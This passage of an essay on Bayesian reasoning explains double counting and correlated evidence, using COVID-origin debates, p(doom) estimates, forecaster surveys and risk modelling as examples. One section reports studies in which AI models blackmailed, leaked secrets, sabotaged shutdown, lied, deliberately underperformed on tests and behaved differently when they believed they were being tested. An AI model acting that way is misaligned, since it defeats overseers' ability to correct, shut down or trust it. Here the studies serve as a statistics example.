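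Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes a $100,000 debate on the same question between Saar Wilf, who founded the Bayesian analysis project Rootclaim, and Peter Miller. Wilf's numbers multiplied to odds of about 530 to 1 for a laboratory leak. Both judges decided in favor of an animal origin. One judge's numbers gave odds of about 1,300 to 1 for an animal origin, but both judges relied mainly on other reasoning. Miller also showed a slide that multiplied about twenty factors and put the probability of a leak at less than one in a trillion trillion, though the blog's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* later explained that he hadn't meant those odds seriously.

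The review uses the slide to show how an estimate can overlook dependence. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that scientists engineering a virus would choose an odd version of a genetic feature, and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add another odd detail. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200. But scientists who make one odd choice may be testing unusual designs, in which case the second choice is much less surprising.

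In *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that Bayesian inference is the right method for this question, because it is hard to decide what counts as data and because "lab leak" and "market leak" each cover many possibilities. As with the bent coin, a vague hypothesis can be enough to make pieces of evidence dependent. Gelman's later post, *Controversy over different estimates of covid origins probabilities* (2025), contrasts the overwhelming odds for a leak with a World Health Organization report that considered an animal origin the best-supported hypothesis but called the question inconclusive.

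### Three findings of misbehavior in AI models

Consider the claim that current training leaves leading AI models with a tendency to act against their developers' wishes in real use, when doing so helps them finish a task or avoid being replaced. Researchers published three findings in 2025 that seem to support it:

- Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, gave 16 models office jobs in simulated companies. Models from every developer they tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to keep their position or reach their goal.
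- Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, found that several models sometimes sabotaged a mechanism that would have shut them down during a simple task, even when told not to interfere with it.
- Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models sometimes broke rules covertly, for example by lying or by deliberately doing badly on a test.

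All three studies tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AI companies train their models on similar text with similar methods. The three studies are therefore weaker evidence about AI in general than three studies of unrelated systems would be.

The three studies also share a basic design, in which researchers placed models in artificial situations where a goal conflicted with a rule or with the wishes of the people in charge. If models treat such situations as fiction or puzzles, all three tests could produce misbehavior that would never occur in real use. The design could also hide misbehavior, since Lynch and colleagues found that Claude, Anthropic's model, misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested than when it stated that the situation was real.

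The choice of what to publish affects all three as well. These groups look for misalignment, and a striking failure makes a better paper than a model that behaved well. Suppose a group tries ten scenarios and publishes if any of them produces misbehavior. If each scenario has a 30% chance of producing it when the claim is true and a 5% chance when it is false, a scenario chosen in advance has a Bayes factor of 6. But the chance that at least one of the ten works is 97% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, so the published finding has a factor of only 2.4. (This treats the scenarios as independent.)

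Suppose an author thinks each of the three findings had a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Each finding then has a Bayes factor of 3, and multiplying the three factors gives 27. This would raise the probability of the claim from 20% to 87%.

To estimate a joint factor, the author needs to say where the 30% comes from. Suppose that if the claim is false, there is a 25% chance that artificial tests of this kind produce misbehavior in models that would behave well in real use. In that case each finding has a 90% chance of appearing. Otherwise each has a 10% chance. The average is still 30%, but each finding now makes the next less surprising:

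| Finding | Chance if the claim is true, given earlier findings | Chance if it is false, given earlier findings | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Second | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |
| Third | 90% | 87% | 1.03 |
| All three | 73% | 18% | 4 |

The joint Bayes factor is 4 instead of 27, and the probability of the claim rises from 20% to 50%. These probabilities are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If the chance that the tests are misleading is 10% instead of 25%, and each finding alone still has a Bayes factor of 3, the joint factor is 8.6 and the probability of the claim rises to 68%. The table also assumes that the findings are independent if the claim is true, which may be wrong if models recognize all three tests and hide the tendency.

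An author who includes these findings should also include the reassuring results from the same studies. After Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow rules against covert behavior, its rate of such behavior fell from 13% to 0.4%, although part of the drop may have come from the model recognizing the tests.

A different kind of evidence would help more than a fourth artificial test. Suppose researchers searched records of ordinary use and found the same tendency, and that such a search had a 90% chance of finding it if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If errors in the search were unrelated to the use of artificial scenarios, its factor of 3 (90% divided by 30%) could multiply the joint factor of 4 in full. The probability of the claim would then rise from 50% to 75%, whereas a fourth artificial test would leave it at about 50%.

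## Checking for evidence counted twice

A finding that depends completely on an earlier one adds nothing to an estimate, and neither does the same finding used a second time. Few authors would list one study on two lines, but double counting also happens in ways that are harder to see:

- the starting probability already reflects a piece of evidence, and the author then adjusts for it again;
- one argument changes the probabilities of two stages;
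- the author uses a piece of evidence and also adjusts for the opinions of people who relied on it.

Robins's June 2025 estimate is a good one to check for all of these, because Robins gave a reason for nearly every number, defended the numbers in a recorded debate and revised them a year later.

### Evidence already in the starting probability

In an invented example from the first section, an author started at 10% and multiplied the odds by 4 after learning that AI models hide their aims from monitors, which gave 31%. If the author had already read about this finding when choosing the 10%, the answer is still 10%, because multiplying by 4 would count the finding twice.

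The author can check by asking what probability they would have given before the finding came out. An estimate of 10% is odds of 1/9, and dividing by 4 to remove the finding's effect gives odds of 1/36, or about 2.7%. If they would have said about 2.7%, the 10% already includes the finding in full. If they would have said 10%, the adjustment is legitimate. The question is hard to answer for well-known evidence, because people don't clearly remember what they thought before they learned of it.

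Gut feelings cause a similar problem when an author uses them to confirm a calculation. Before writing the post, Robins believed that p(doom) was between 1% and 5%, and the calculated 2.76% fell near the middle of that range. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a 2025 debate with Robins, the podcast host Liron Shapira remarked on how well the calculation matched Robins's intuition. Robins replied that the intuition came from having already thought about the same adjustments. If so, the match is not additional evidence for the number. Jason, a commenter on the post, suspected that Robins would have chosen different adjustments if the eleven claims had given a different total.

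### One argument at two stages

The eleven claims come from Shapira, whose own p(doom) is about 50%. Nearly all are reasons catastrophe might not happen. Robins gave no number to the claim that AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace, because it seemed to repeat the question of whether people could stop a misaligned AI in time. Leaving out a duplicate is the right way to deal with it.

Another pair of claims may overlap. Robins gave a 30% chance that intelligence yields moral goodness and a 40% chance that AI will be aligned with human interests by default. AI could be aligned by default because intelligence yields moral goodness, so the 40% should be the chance of default alignment assuming that it does not. Otherwise the same possibility lowers the risk estimate twice.

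The size of the possible error follows from Robins's published numbers. The chance that AI becomes powerful enough to be a threat by 2040 is 83% (0.85 × 0.99 × 0.99). The rest of the main route is:

| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI is powerful enough to be a threat | 83% | 83% |
| Intelligence doesn't make it good | 70% | 58% |
| It tries to take over | 50% | 29% |
| Deliberate work to align it fails | 80% | 23% |
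| People don't stop it in time | 80% | 19% |
| It doesn't spare humanity | 99% | 18% |

Robins gives a 20% chance that things go badly even if AI is harmless or aligned, which contributes the other 12 percentage points of the 30.63%. If the 40% for default alignment already includes AI that becomes good because it is intelligent, the separate 30% should be removed, which raises the total from 30.6% to 36.6%.

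Shapira asked a similar question about default alignment and the claim that people can solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. Robins answered that the first is about what happens without a concentrated effort, and the second is about whether such an effort would work if AI starts out misaligned. Under that wording, the two estimates are distinct, because the second applies only if default alignment has failed.

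A single finding can still affect two stages. After reading about the blackmail experiments by Lynch and colleagues, Robins lowered the chance of default alignment from 40% to 15%, which raised the total for the eleven claims from 30.6% to 37.5%. Robins left the chance that deliberate work succeeds at 20%. Lowering that number as well would be reasonable only if the experiments also showed that misalignment is hard to fix. The 20% is already conditional on models starting out misaligned, so evidence that they do is little reason to change it.

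### Opinions that rest on evidence already used

Robins adjusted the 30.63% by factors of 0.75 for the failure of past predictions of doom, 0.2 for the views of superforecasters and 0.6 for the calm of insiders (AI developers and officials). Applying these factors to the odds, as Bayes factors require, corrects the result to 3.8%, but the three considerations still overlap.

Superforecasters also know that past predictions of doom have failed, and they have probably taken this into account. The 0.12% behind the factor of 0.2 comes from the skeptical side of a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the participants' reasons. The skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Robins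 gives similar reasons for the 0.75, including that someone who believes "Nothing Ever Happens" will usually be right.

Superforecasters can see how AI companies and governments behave, too, so the factor of 0.6 may also overlap with the 0.2. The table shows how much this could matter:

| Factors applied to the odds | P(doom) |
|---|---|
| Past predictions, superforecasters and insiders | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters and insiders | 5.0% |
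| Superforecasters only | 8.1% |
| None | 30.6% |

The 8.1% figure is right if superforecasters have given full weight to the other two considerations, and the 3.8% figure is right if they have ignored both. The right figure is probably between the two.

The factor for insiders also shares a premise with one of the eleven claims. Robins gave a 20% chance that people would stop a misaligned AI, partly because AI companies don't "have a death wish" and would respond to a serious threat. Robins also treated the companies' calm as evidence of safety because the people running them are "not suicidal". These are different inferences, but if people at AI companies are willing to take large risks with their own lives, the 20% and the factor for insiders are both wrong in the same direction.

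Shapira raised a more basic objection to the 0.75. Even if humanity were going to die out in 2027, people in 2025 would observe that it had never died out. The observation is equally likely in a doomed world and a safe one, so its Bayes factor is 1. Robins conceded that the adjustment was "not properly Bayesian reasoning" but still wanted to include it somewhere. The case for counting the failed predictions themselves is better, because they are evidence about how far to trust people who predict doom.

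Shapira also objected that Robins had picked the three factors by hand and assumed they were independent. Someone else could add a factor that raises the risk, such as the mass extinctions in Earth's past. By the end of the debate, Robins had weakened the factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 and raised his estimate from about 3% to 8%. Applying the new factors to odds gives 12%.

Another weakness of the 0.12% is that it comes from a group chosen for its skepticism, so it can't show what superforecasters in general believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* explains that the study brought together 22 people because they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. In another study that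 Lohn cites, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Shapira mentioned that Samotsvety, a well-known forecasting group, had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 32%.

### Robins's revision

In August 2026 Robins, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, called the earlier method of adjusting by Bayes factors "completely wrong". The new estimate drops the factors for past predictions and insiders, which removes the overlaps described above. It then takes a weighted average of two numbers, with 40% of the weight on Robins's own total from the claims, now 42.22%, and 60% on the superforecasters' median of 0.88%:

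0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

Most of the increase comes from the new method. Robins gives the earlier estimate as 3.38%, the updated version based on 37.5%. Multiplying the new total by the three old factors would have given only 3.8%.

Robins had good reasons for dropping the two factors. Many past predictions of doom came from cranks and religious groups, whereas the current warnings come partly from leading AI researchers. Insiders are no longer calm, either. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior leaders, signed a statement asking the US government to help slow progress across the industry. But if the insiders' calm was evidence of safety, their alarm should be evidence of danger, with a factor above 1. Robins gives it no separate weight. The claims already reflect some of the same news, because Robins raised from 20% to 30% the chance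 that people stop a misaligned AI, based on the reaction to recent accidents. Anyone who adds a factor for the alarm should therefore ask what it shows beyond that.

Bayes factors for people's opinions are hard to estimate, but calling them "completely wrong" is too harsh. Estimating one for the superforecasters' opinion requires the probability that they would give such a low number if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and the probability that they would do so if it isn't. Robins found no established rule for this and describes the 60% as largely arbitrary.

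The 60% weight can still be tested by converting it to a Bayes factor. Moving from 42.22% to 17.42% is equivalent to a Bayes factor of 0.29, so the weight implies that superforecasters are about 3.5 times as likely to give a median this low in a safe world as in a doomed one. That seems plausible if superforecasters know something about AI risk but also tend to give low probabilities to anything unprecedented.

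With a weighted average, it hardly matters how low the superforecasters' number is. If they had said 0%, the result would still have been 16.9%. Robins mentions that a logarithmic adjustment was another option. It averages the logarithms of the odds, and with the same weights it gives 4.9%:

odds = (0.731)^0.4 × (0.00888)^0.6 = 0.052

The choice between these averages therefore matters more than most of the eleven claims. The ordinary average makes sense if Robins thinks there is a 60% chance that the superforecasters' number is the right one to use and a 40% chance that the number from the claims is. The logarithmic average makes sense if both numbers are imperfect readings of the same evidence. It implies that the superforecasters' low median is about 14 times as likely in a safe world as in a doomed one, which is a lot of trust to place in forecasts of an event with no precedent.

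Robins lowered the weight he gives superforecasters from what he describes as 80% the year before, partly because they have underestimated AI progress. They had given a 2.3% chance to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. But the superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2026 knew about that result, and their estimates of catastrophe were higher than in earlier surveys. Giving their new estimates less weight because of the old mistake may correct for an error the superforecasters have already corrected themselves.

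The two numbers in the average also describe different events. The 0.88% estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least a tenth of humanity. About 9 percentage points of Robins's 42.22% come from futures in which AI is harmless or aligned but things still go badly, for example under a permanent dictatorship. A superforecaster could think such a future quite likely and still answer 0.88%.

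### Combining experts who read the same articles

The same choice arises when an author combines several experts' estimates. Lohn imagines two experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. Lohn's brief argues for alternatives to ordinary probability, but if neither expert sets anything aside for ignorance, one of its methods gives the same answer as Bayes' rule, 4.2%, which is far below either expert's estimate.

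To see why, suppose both experts started from the same prior and then saw independent evidence. The odds that reflect all the evidence are

combined odds = (odds of expert A × odds of expert B) / prior odds

The division is necessary because each expert's odds already include the prior, and multiplying them counts it twice. A probability of 15% is odds of 0.176 and 20% is odds of 0.25. The result depends heavily on where the experts started:

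| Assumption about the experts | Combined odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence, prior of 50% | 0.176 × 0.25 / 1 = 0.044 | 4.2% |
| The same evidence, judged differently | √(0.176 × 0.25) = 0.21 | 17% |
| Independent evidence, prior of 5% | 0.176 × 0.25 / 0.053 = 0.84 | 46% |

An expert who moved from 50% to 15% must have seen strong evidence against catastrophe. If another expert moved from 50% to 20% on different evidence, the combined probability falls below both estimates. But if both experts started at 5%, they saw evidence for catastrophe, with Bayes factors of 3.4 and 4.75, and combining that evidence raises the probability to 46%.

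Lohn notes that treating ignorance in this way amounts to a prior of 50%. The 4.2% is therefore correct only for an expert who started from an even chance of an unprecedented catastrophe and then found strong evidence that brought it down to 15%, and few people would arrive at 15% that way.

The 17% comes from logarithmic pooling, a weighted geometric average of the experts' probabilities, rescaled so that the chances of catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to 100%. For a yes-or-no question this is the same as a weighted geometric average of the odds:

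pooled odds = (odds of expert A)^w × (odds of expert B)^(1 − w)

With equal weights, w is 1/2. The exponents add up to 1, so evidence that both experts used counts once in total. In the calculation for independent experts, each exponent is 1, so shared evidence counts twice. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who read the same articles about AI risk but reach different conclusions. It suits them because they disagree about how to interpret the evidence, and an article doesn't become more informative when a second expert reads it.

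Experts' evidence usually overlaps only partly. With a correlation of 0.5 between the experts, the earlier formula for the effective number of findings gives a combined estimate of 11% from a prior of 50% and 25% from a prior of 5%. As the correlation approaches 1, both estimates approach 17% and the prior no longer matters.

Lohn also favors logarithmic pooling because it has a property called external Bayesianity. This means that if everyone learns the same new fact, pooling before they update gives the same answer as pooling afterwards. Take two people at 1% and 50% who learn of a finding with a Bayes factor of 3:

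| Method | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 51% | 39% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 23% | 23% |

(Lohn explains the property as the order of combining experts not mattering, but an ordinary average can pass that test too.)

The weakness of logarithmic pooling is that one very confident person can dominate the result. Pooling the 20% and 0.12% from the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gives 1.7%, compared with 10% for an ordinary average. If the skeptical group had said 0.0001% instead of 0.12%, the pooled figure would be 0.05%. An author should use this method only after checking that extreme estimates reflect knowledge and not just a habit of using very small numbers.

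### How much separate information a survey contains

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a survey from May and June 2026. The survey defined a catastrophe as an event, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts also gave estimates for slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

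The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall medians and those of four leading AI models that the institute questioned in September. The superforecasters' medians below are as Robins reports them.

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
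| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Superforecasters put the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050 at 70%, higher than the experts' 62% and the public's 35%. Their main disagreement with the experts is over whether such harm could grow into a global catastrophe, which they consider less likely.

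An author should treat each median as one opinion. Treating the respondents as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence would be correlation neglect, because they read much of the same news and research and their written reasons overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both optimists and pessimists thought rapid progress would raise the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. If an author has already used this argument at one of the stages, the survey partly repeats it.

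Respondents may also have little time to look for new evidence. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys, each of which covered several topics. That is enough time to apply what they already know, and some of them surely know things that outsiders don't, but we can't tell from the median which experts those are or what they know.

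Some surveys make the answers more dependent by design. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. In a Delphi study, participants usually see a summary of the group's answers before they answer again. This can correct misunderstandings, but it also means that agreement in the last round comes partly from participants seeing one another's views.

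The AI models may not be a separate source either. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned them after the experts' results were public, and the models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. An author who combines the models' median with the experts' should first find out whether the models had access to the survey results.

Doubts about AI progress are especially easy to count twice. If an author multiplies a 50% chance of rapid progress by the experts' overall risk estimate of 2% for 2050, the resulting 1% counts the chance of slow progress twice, because the 2% already allows for it. The author should instead multiply the 50% by the experts' 5% estimate for rapid progress, which gives 2.5%, and then add the risk from scenarios where progress is slower.

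### When to defer to people who agree

Low estimates from many respected people are a reason to lower one's own, even if one doesn't know their arguments. Robins told Shapira that someone who is 99% sure vaccines are dangerous should drop below 10% on learning what the experts think. Shapira replied that vaccine experts agree about why vaccines are safe, whereas people who expect AI to go well disagree about why it will. Robins accepted that he would trust superforecasters' conclusion less if a third of them thought AGI was far off, a third thought it would be aligned by default and a third trusted in alignment research.

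Suppose catastrophe happens only if three safeguards all fail. Each of three forecasters gives a different safeguard a 98% chance of working and the other two a 20% chance. Each forecaster's p(doom) is then 1.3% (0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8), so they seem to agree. But averaged across the forecasters, each safeguard has a 46% chance of working and a 54% chance of failing, and multiplying the average chances of failure gives a p(doom) of 16% (0.54³).

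The 1.3% is right if one of the forecasters is correct about all three safeguards, even if nobody knows which one. The 16% is more reasonable if the three forecasters are equally good judges of each safeguard, because two of them think that any given safeguard will probably fail. So an author should look at the respondents' reasons as well as their numbers before deferring to a low median.

How to use the other person's estimate also depends on what they know. If they have evidence the author lacks, their estimate can count as new evidence, measured by how far it has moved from their prior. If they have read the same material but may be better at judging it, pooling the two estimates is more appropriate. If they got their number from the author, or from someone whose view the author has already included, it should have no further effect.

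### A ledger of evidence

The best protection against double counting is a list in which each item of evidence appears once, with the place where it enters the estimate. A second column should name any other number it could affect. Here is part of such a ledger for Robins's 2025 estimate:

| Item | Where it enters | Where it could enter again | What to do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in which AI models misbehave | Chance of alignment by default | Chance that deliberate alignment work succeeds | Assume default alignment has failed, and ask what the tests add |
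| Hope that intelligence makes AI good | Its own claim | Chance of alignment by default | Estimate this assuming the hope is false |
| Developers' wish to survive | Chance that people stop a misaligned AI | Factor for insiders' calm | Ask whether both numbers would be wrong if developers accept large risks |
| Failed predictions of doom | Superforecasters' estimates | Separate factor of 0.75 | Remove the factor, or keep only what superforecasters have overlooked |
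| Doubts about AI progress | Chance of AGI by 2040 | Superforecasters' estimates | Use estimates that assume rapid progress, if there are any |
| Superforecasters' estimates | Pooled with the author's total at the end | Any claim where the author deferred to them | Estimate the claims without them |

You can fill in the columns by imagining, for each item, that you learned it was false, for example that a researcher had invented the results of an experiment. Every number you would then change depends on that item. If there are two such numbers, the author should be able to explain what the item contributes to the second after already using it for the first. If they can't, the item should count only once.

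An author should add other people's estimates last and publish the total both with and without them. In 2026, Robins gave 42.22% without them and 17.42% with them. A reader who wants to give Robins and the superforecasters equal weight should average 42.22% with the superforecasters' 0.88%, which gives 22%. Averaging 17.42% with 0.88% gives 9%, but the superforecasters then have 80% of the weight, because the 17.42% already includes their estimate.

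## Carrying uncertainty and shared causes through the model

An author who assigns a stage a probability of 50% may think that anything from 10% to 90% is defensible. A single number doesn't show this range, so risk analysts often replace it with a distribution, which gives a weight to each possible value. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from each stage's distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a range of products, and the author must choose how to summarize them.

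### Why the averages of a product differ

Suppose an estimate has two stages, and for each of them the author thinks that 10%, 50% and 90% are equally likely to be the right number. If the stages are independent, there are nine equally likely products:

| | Second stage 10% | Second stage 50% | Second stage 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage 10% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| First stage 50% | 5% | 25% | 45% |
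| First stage 90% | 9% | 45% | 81% |

The mean of the nine products is 25%, their median is 9%, and their geometric mean (the ninth root of all nine multiplied together) is 13%. The median is low because a product is high only when both of its numbers are high. With three such stages, the mean is 12.5% and the median is 4.5%.

The author could have found the mean without a simulation by multiplying 50% by 50%. When stages are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. Adding uncertainty to each stage therefore doesn't lower the mean.

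Suppose a shared cause moves both stages together, so that only the products on the diagonal (1%, 25% and 81%) can occur. The mean rises to 36% and the median to 25%, but the geometric mean stays at 13%. The geometric mean of a product always equals the product of the geometric means, whether or not the stages are connected, so reporting only the geometric mean hides the effect of a shared cause.

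### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Alex Bates, a health economist writing as Froolow, ran a simulation of this kind in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest. Bates concluded that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is probably below 3%.

The numbers came from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. They gave probabilities for six stages adapted from Carlsmith's report, assuming that someone invents AGI. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. When Bates asked directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%.

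For each simulated forecast, the computer picked one respondent's answer to the first question at random, then picked again for the second question, and so on through all six. It did this 5,000 times:

| Summary of the simulated forecasts | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 1.6% |
| Mean | 9.6% |
| Share with a risk below 3% | About half |
| Share with a risk of 50% or more | About 5% |

Bates argues that people wrongly expect high and low answers to cancel out. Six draws of 60% multiply to a risk of about 5%. If the fifth draw is 10% instead, the product is already down to about 1%, and even a draw of 100% at the last stage can't raise it.

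This explains why so many of the products are low, but not why their mean is lower. With independent draws, the mean should equal the product of the average answers, but it is 9.6%, about half of the 18.7% those averages give. So the published averages can't be ordinary means of the numbers in the simulation. Bates converted the answers to odds, so the averages may be geometric means of odds, which tend to be higher than ordinary means when most answers are high.

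Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilizations. They wanted the probability that there are none, and the average number of civilizations can be a poor guide to that. If a coin toss decided between 10 billion civilizations and none, the average would be 5 billion, but there would still be a 50% chance that there are none. Bates's products are already probabilities of catastrophe, so their mean is the overall probability of catastrophe. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 0% or 20%, that probability is 10%.

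The 3% also excludes the risk that someone deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity. One of the six stages is that nobody does this, and respondents put its probability at 62.5% on average. If the computer draws a low number for this stage, the result counts as a low-risk world, even though someone in that world probably does give AGI such a task. Bates is clear that the estimate covers only out-of-control AI, so it is not a p(doom) from all causes.

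### The objection that optimism runs across stages

Readers of the essay objected that the simulation mixes different people's answers. Someone who is optimistic about one stage is often optimistic about the others, but the simulation picks a new respondent for each stage, which removes this correlation.

Suppose one respondent gives all six stages 90% and another gives them all 30%. Multiplying the stages gives 53% for the first respondent and 0.07% for the second, with a mean of 27%. If a simulation instead draws one of the two respondents at random for each stage, the mean is only 4.7%, because most of the simulated forecasts use 90% for some stages and 30% for others, a combination neither respondent gave. This is the earlier two-world example with people in place of worlds.

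Bates had already called the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and agreed that this was the best argument against it. But Bates thought the conclusion would survive. The answers were more correlated than chance would explain, mostly because of the question about how hard alignment is. Merging closely related stages had also left the geometric mean about the same. Bates then multiplied each respondent's own six answers together:

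| | Answers mixed between people | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Bates judged this difference to be neither obviously negligible nor obviously fatal, given that the estimates span orders of magnitude. That is fair for the claim that many people's estimates imply a low risk, but too generous for the claim that the risk is lower than people thought, because the mean is back near the 18.7% Bates started with. The geometric mean is a poor measure of the effect of dependence. If Bates calculated it from probabilities rather than odds, dependence can't have changed it, and the rise to 2.3% must have another cause, such as questions that some respondents skipped.

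### Which summary a decision needs

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is 50% and a 90% chance that it is 1%. The mean is 5.9%, the median is 1% and the geometric mean is 1.5%. In 1,000 such situations we should expect 59 catastrophes, which is what the mean predicts. Now suppose a safeguard would remove the whole risk, at a cost equal to 3% of the loss from a catastrophe:

| Policy | Expected cost, as a share of the loss |
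|---|---|
| Never buy the safeguard | 5.9% |
| Always buy it | 3% |
| Find out which risk is the true one, then buy only if it is 50% | 1.2%, plus the cost of finding out |

Someone who has to decide now should use the mean. The median and the geometric mean are both below 3%, so anyone relying on them would turn down a safeguard that is worth nearly twice its price.

Bates compares acting on the mean to making trousers for the average person, who has slightly fewer than two legs. The comparison works when we can find out which case we are in before choosing, as a tailor can. In the example, finding out would be worth up to 1.8% of the loss, which supports Bates's recommendation to spend much more on learning whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. Calculating that value requires the full distribution, so an author should publish it along with the mean.

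### Modeling a shared cause

The simplest way to include dependence is to estimate every stage separately under a few scenarios, as in the earlier two-world examples. Take the invented chain of very capable AI (A, 60%), power-seeking (B, 40%) and failed containment (C, 25%), this time with three scenarios. Suppose A is equally likely in all of them, but B and C depend on how hard alignment is:

| Alignment is | Chance of scenario | B | C | All three stages |
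|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 15% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Moderately hard | 40% | 45% | 25% | 6.8% |
| Very hard | 20% | 80% | 55% | 26.4% |

Weighting the last column by the chance of each scenario gives 8.3%, compared with 6% for the original chain. The very hard scenario has only a 20% chance but accounts for nearly two thirds of the risk. To add uncertainty about the stages themselves, the computer should first draw a scenario and then draw values for B and C that fit that scenario.

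A Bayesian network does the same for many causes at once. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, points out that such a network makes the assumed causes explicit and lets analysts update their estimates as test results or incidents come in. In the example, arrows would run from the difficulty of alignment to B and to C. If we learned that AI systems were seeking power, the chance that alignment is very hard would rise from 20% to 40%, and the chance that people fail to contain the systems from 25% to 35%.

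The tables can become very large. A node with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a shortcut called a noisy OR gate, for cases where any one cause can be enough. It needs one number per cause, which is the chance that this cause alone produces the effect:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

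The formula includes only the causes that are present. If two causes are present, with 30% and 20% chances of producing the outcome on their own, the combined chance is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%. The formula assumes that the causes act independently, so the model still needs a separate node for anything that drives them both.

Nuclear safety analysts have a simpler tool for safeguards that fail together. A flood or a maintenance error can disable every backup pump in a plant at once. The beta-factor model treats a share β of each component's failures as coming from a common cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, explains that this cause makes every component in the group fail simultaneously. If each component fails with probability Q, the common cause has a probability of c = βQ, and

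P(all n components fail) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

Here q is the chance that a component fails for reasons of its own, and the analyst chooses it so that each component's total chance of failure is still Q. The simplest version of the model drops the last term, because it is usually tiny. For safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, with a β of 10%:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a common cause |
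|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Adding more safeguards of this kind can't reduce the risk below 1%, the probability of the common cause. The last term matters more when failures are likely. The moderate optimist in the survival-stories model gave each of four layers a 50% chance of failing. With a β of 20%, their p(doom) rises from 6.25% to 13.5%.

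The handbook of the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, also lists two models with more detail, the alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter models. They allow a cause to disable only some components. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants mostly use these two. Nuclear analysts can estimate such models' parameters from records of past failures. Someone estimating AI risk has to guess β, but can try several values and see how much the answer changes.

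### A model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

SaferAI, a nonprofit organization that works on AI risk management, has used a Bayesian network to estimate the harm from criminals and governments who use AI for hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine types of attack, such as ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For each type they estimated

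yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the chance that an attacker completes a series of steps, including getting into a system and running malicious code there. The network handles dependence between these numbers in three places.

The top node represents the AI's ability, measured by the hardest task it can complete on one of two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts estimated how each factor would change at different levels of ability, so a more capable AI can raise the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage at the same time.

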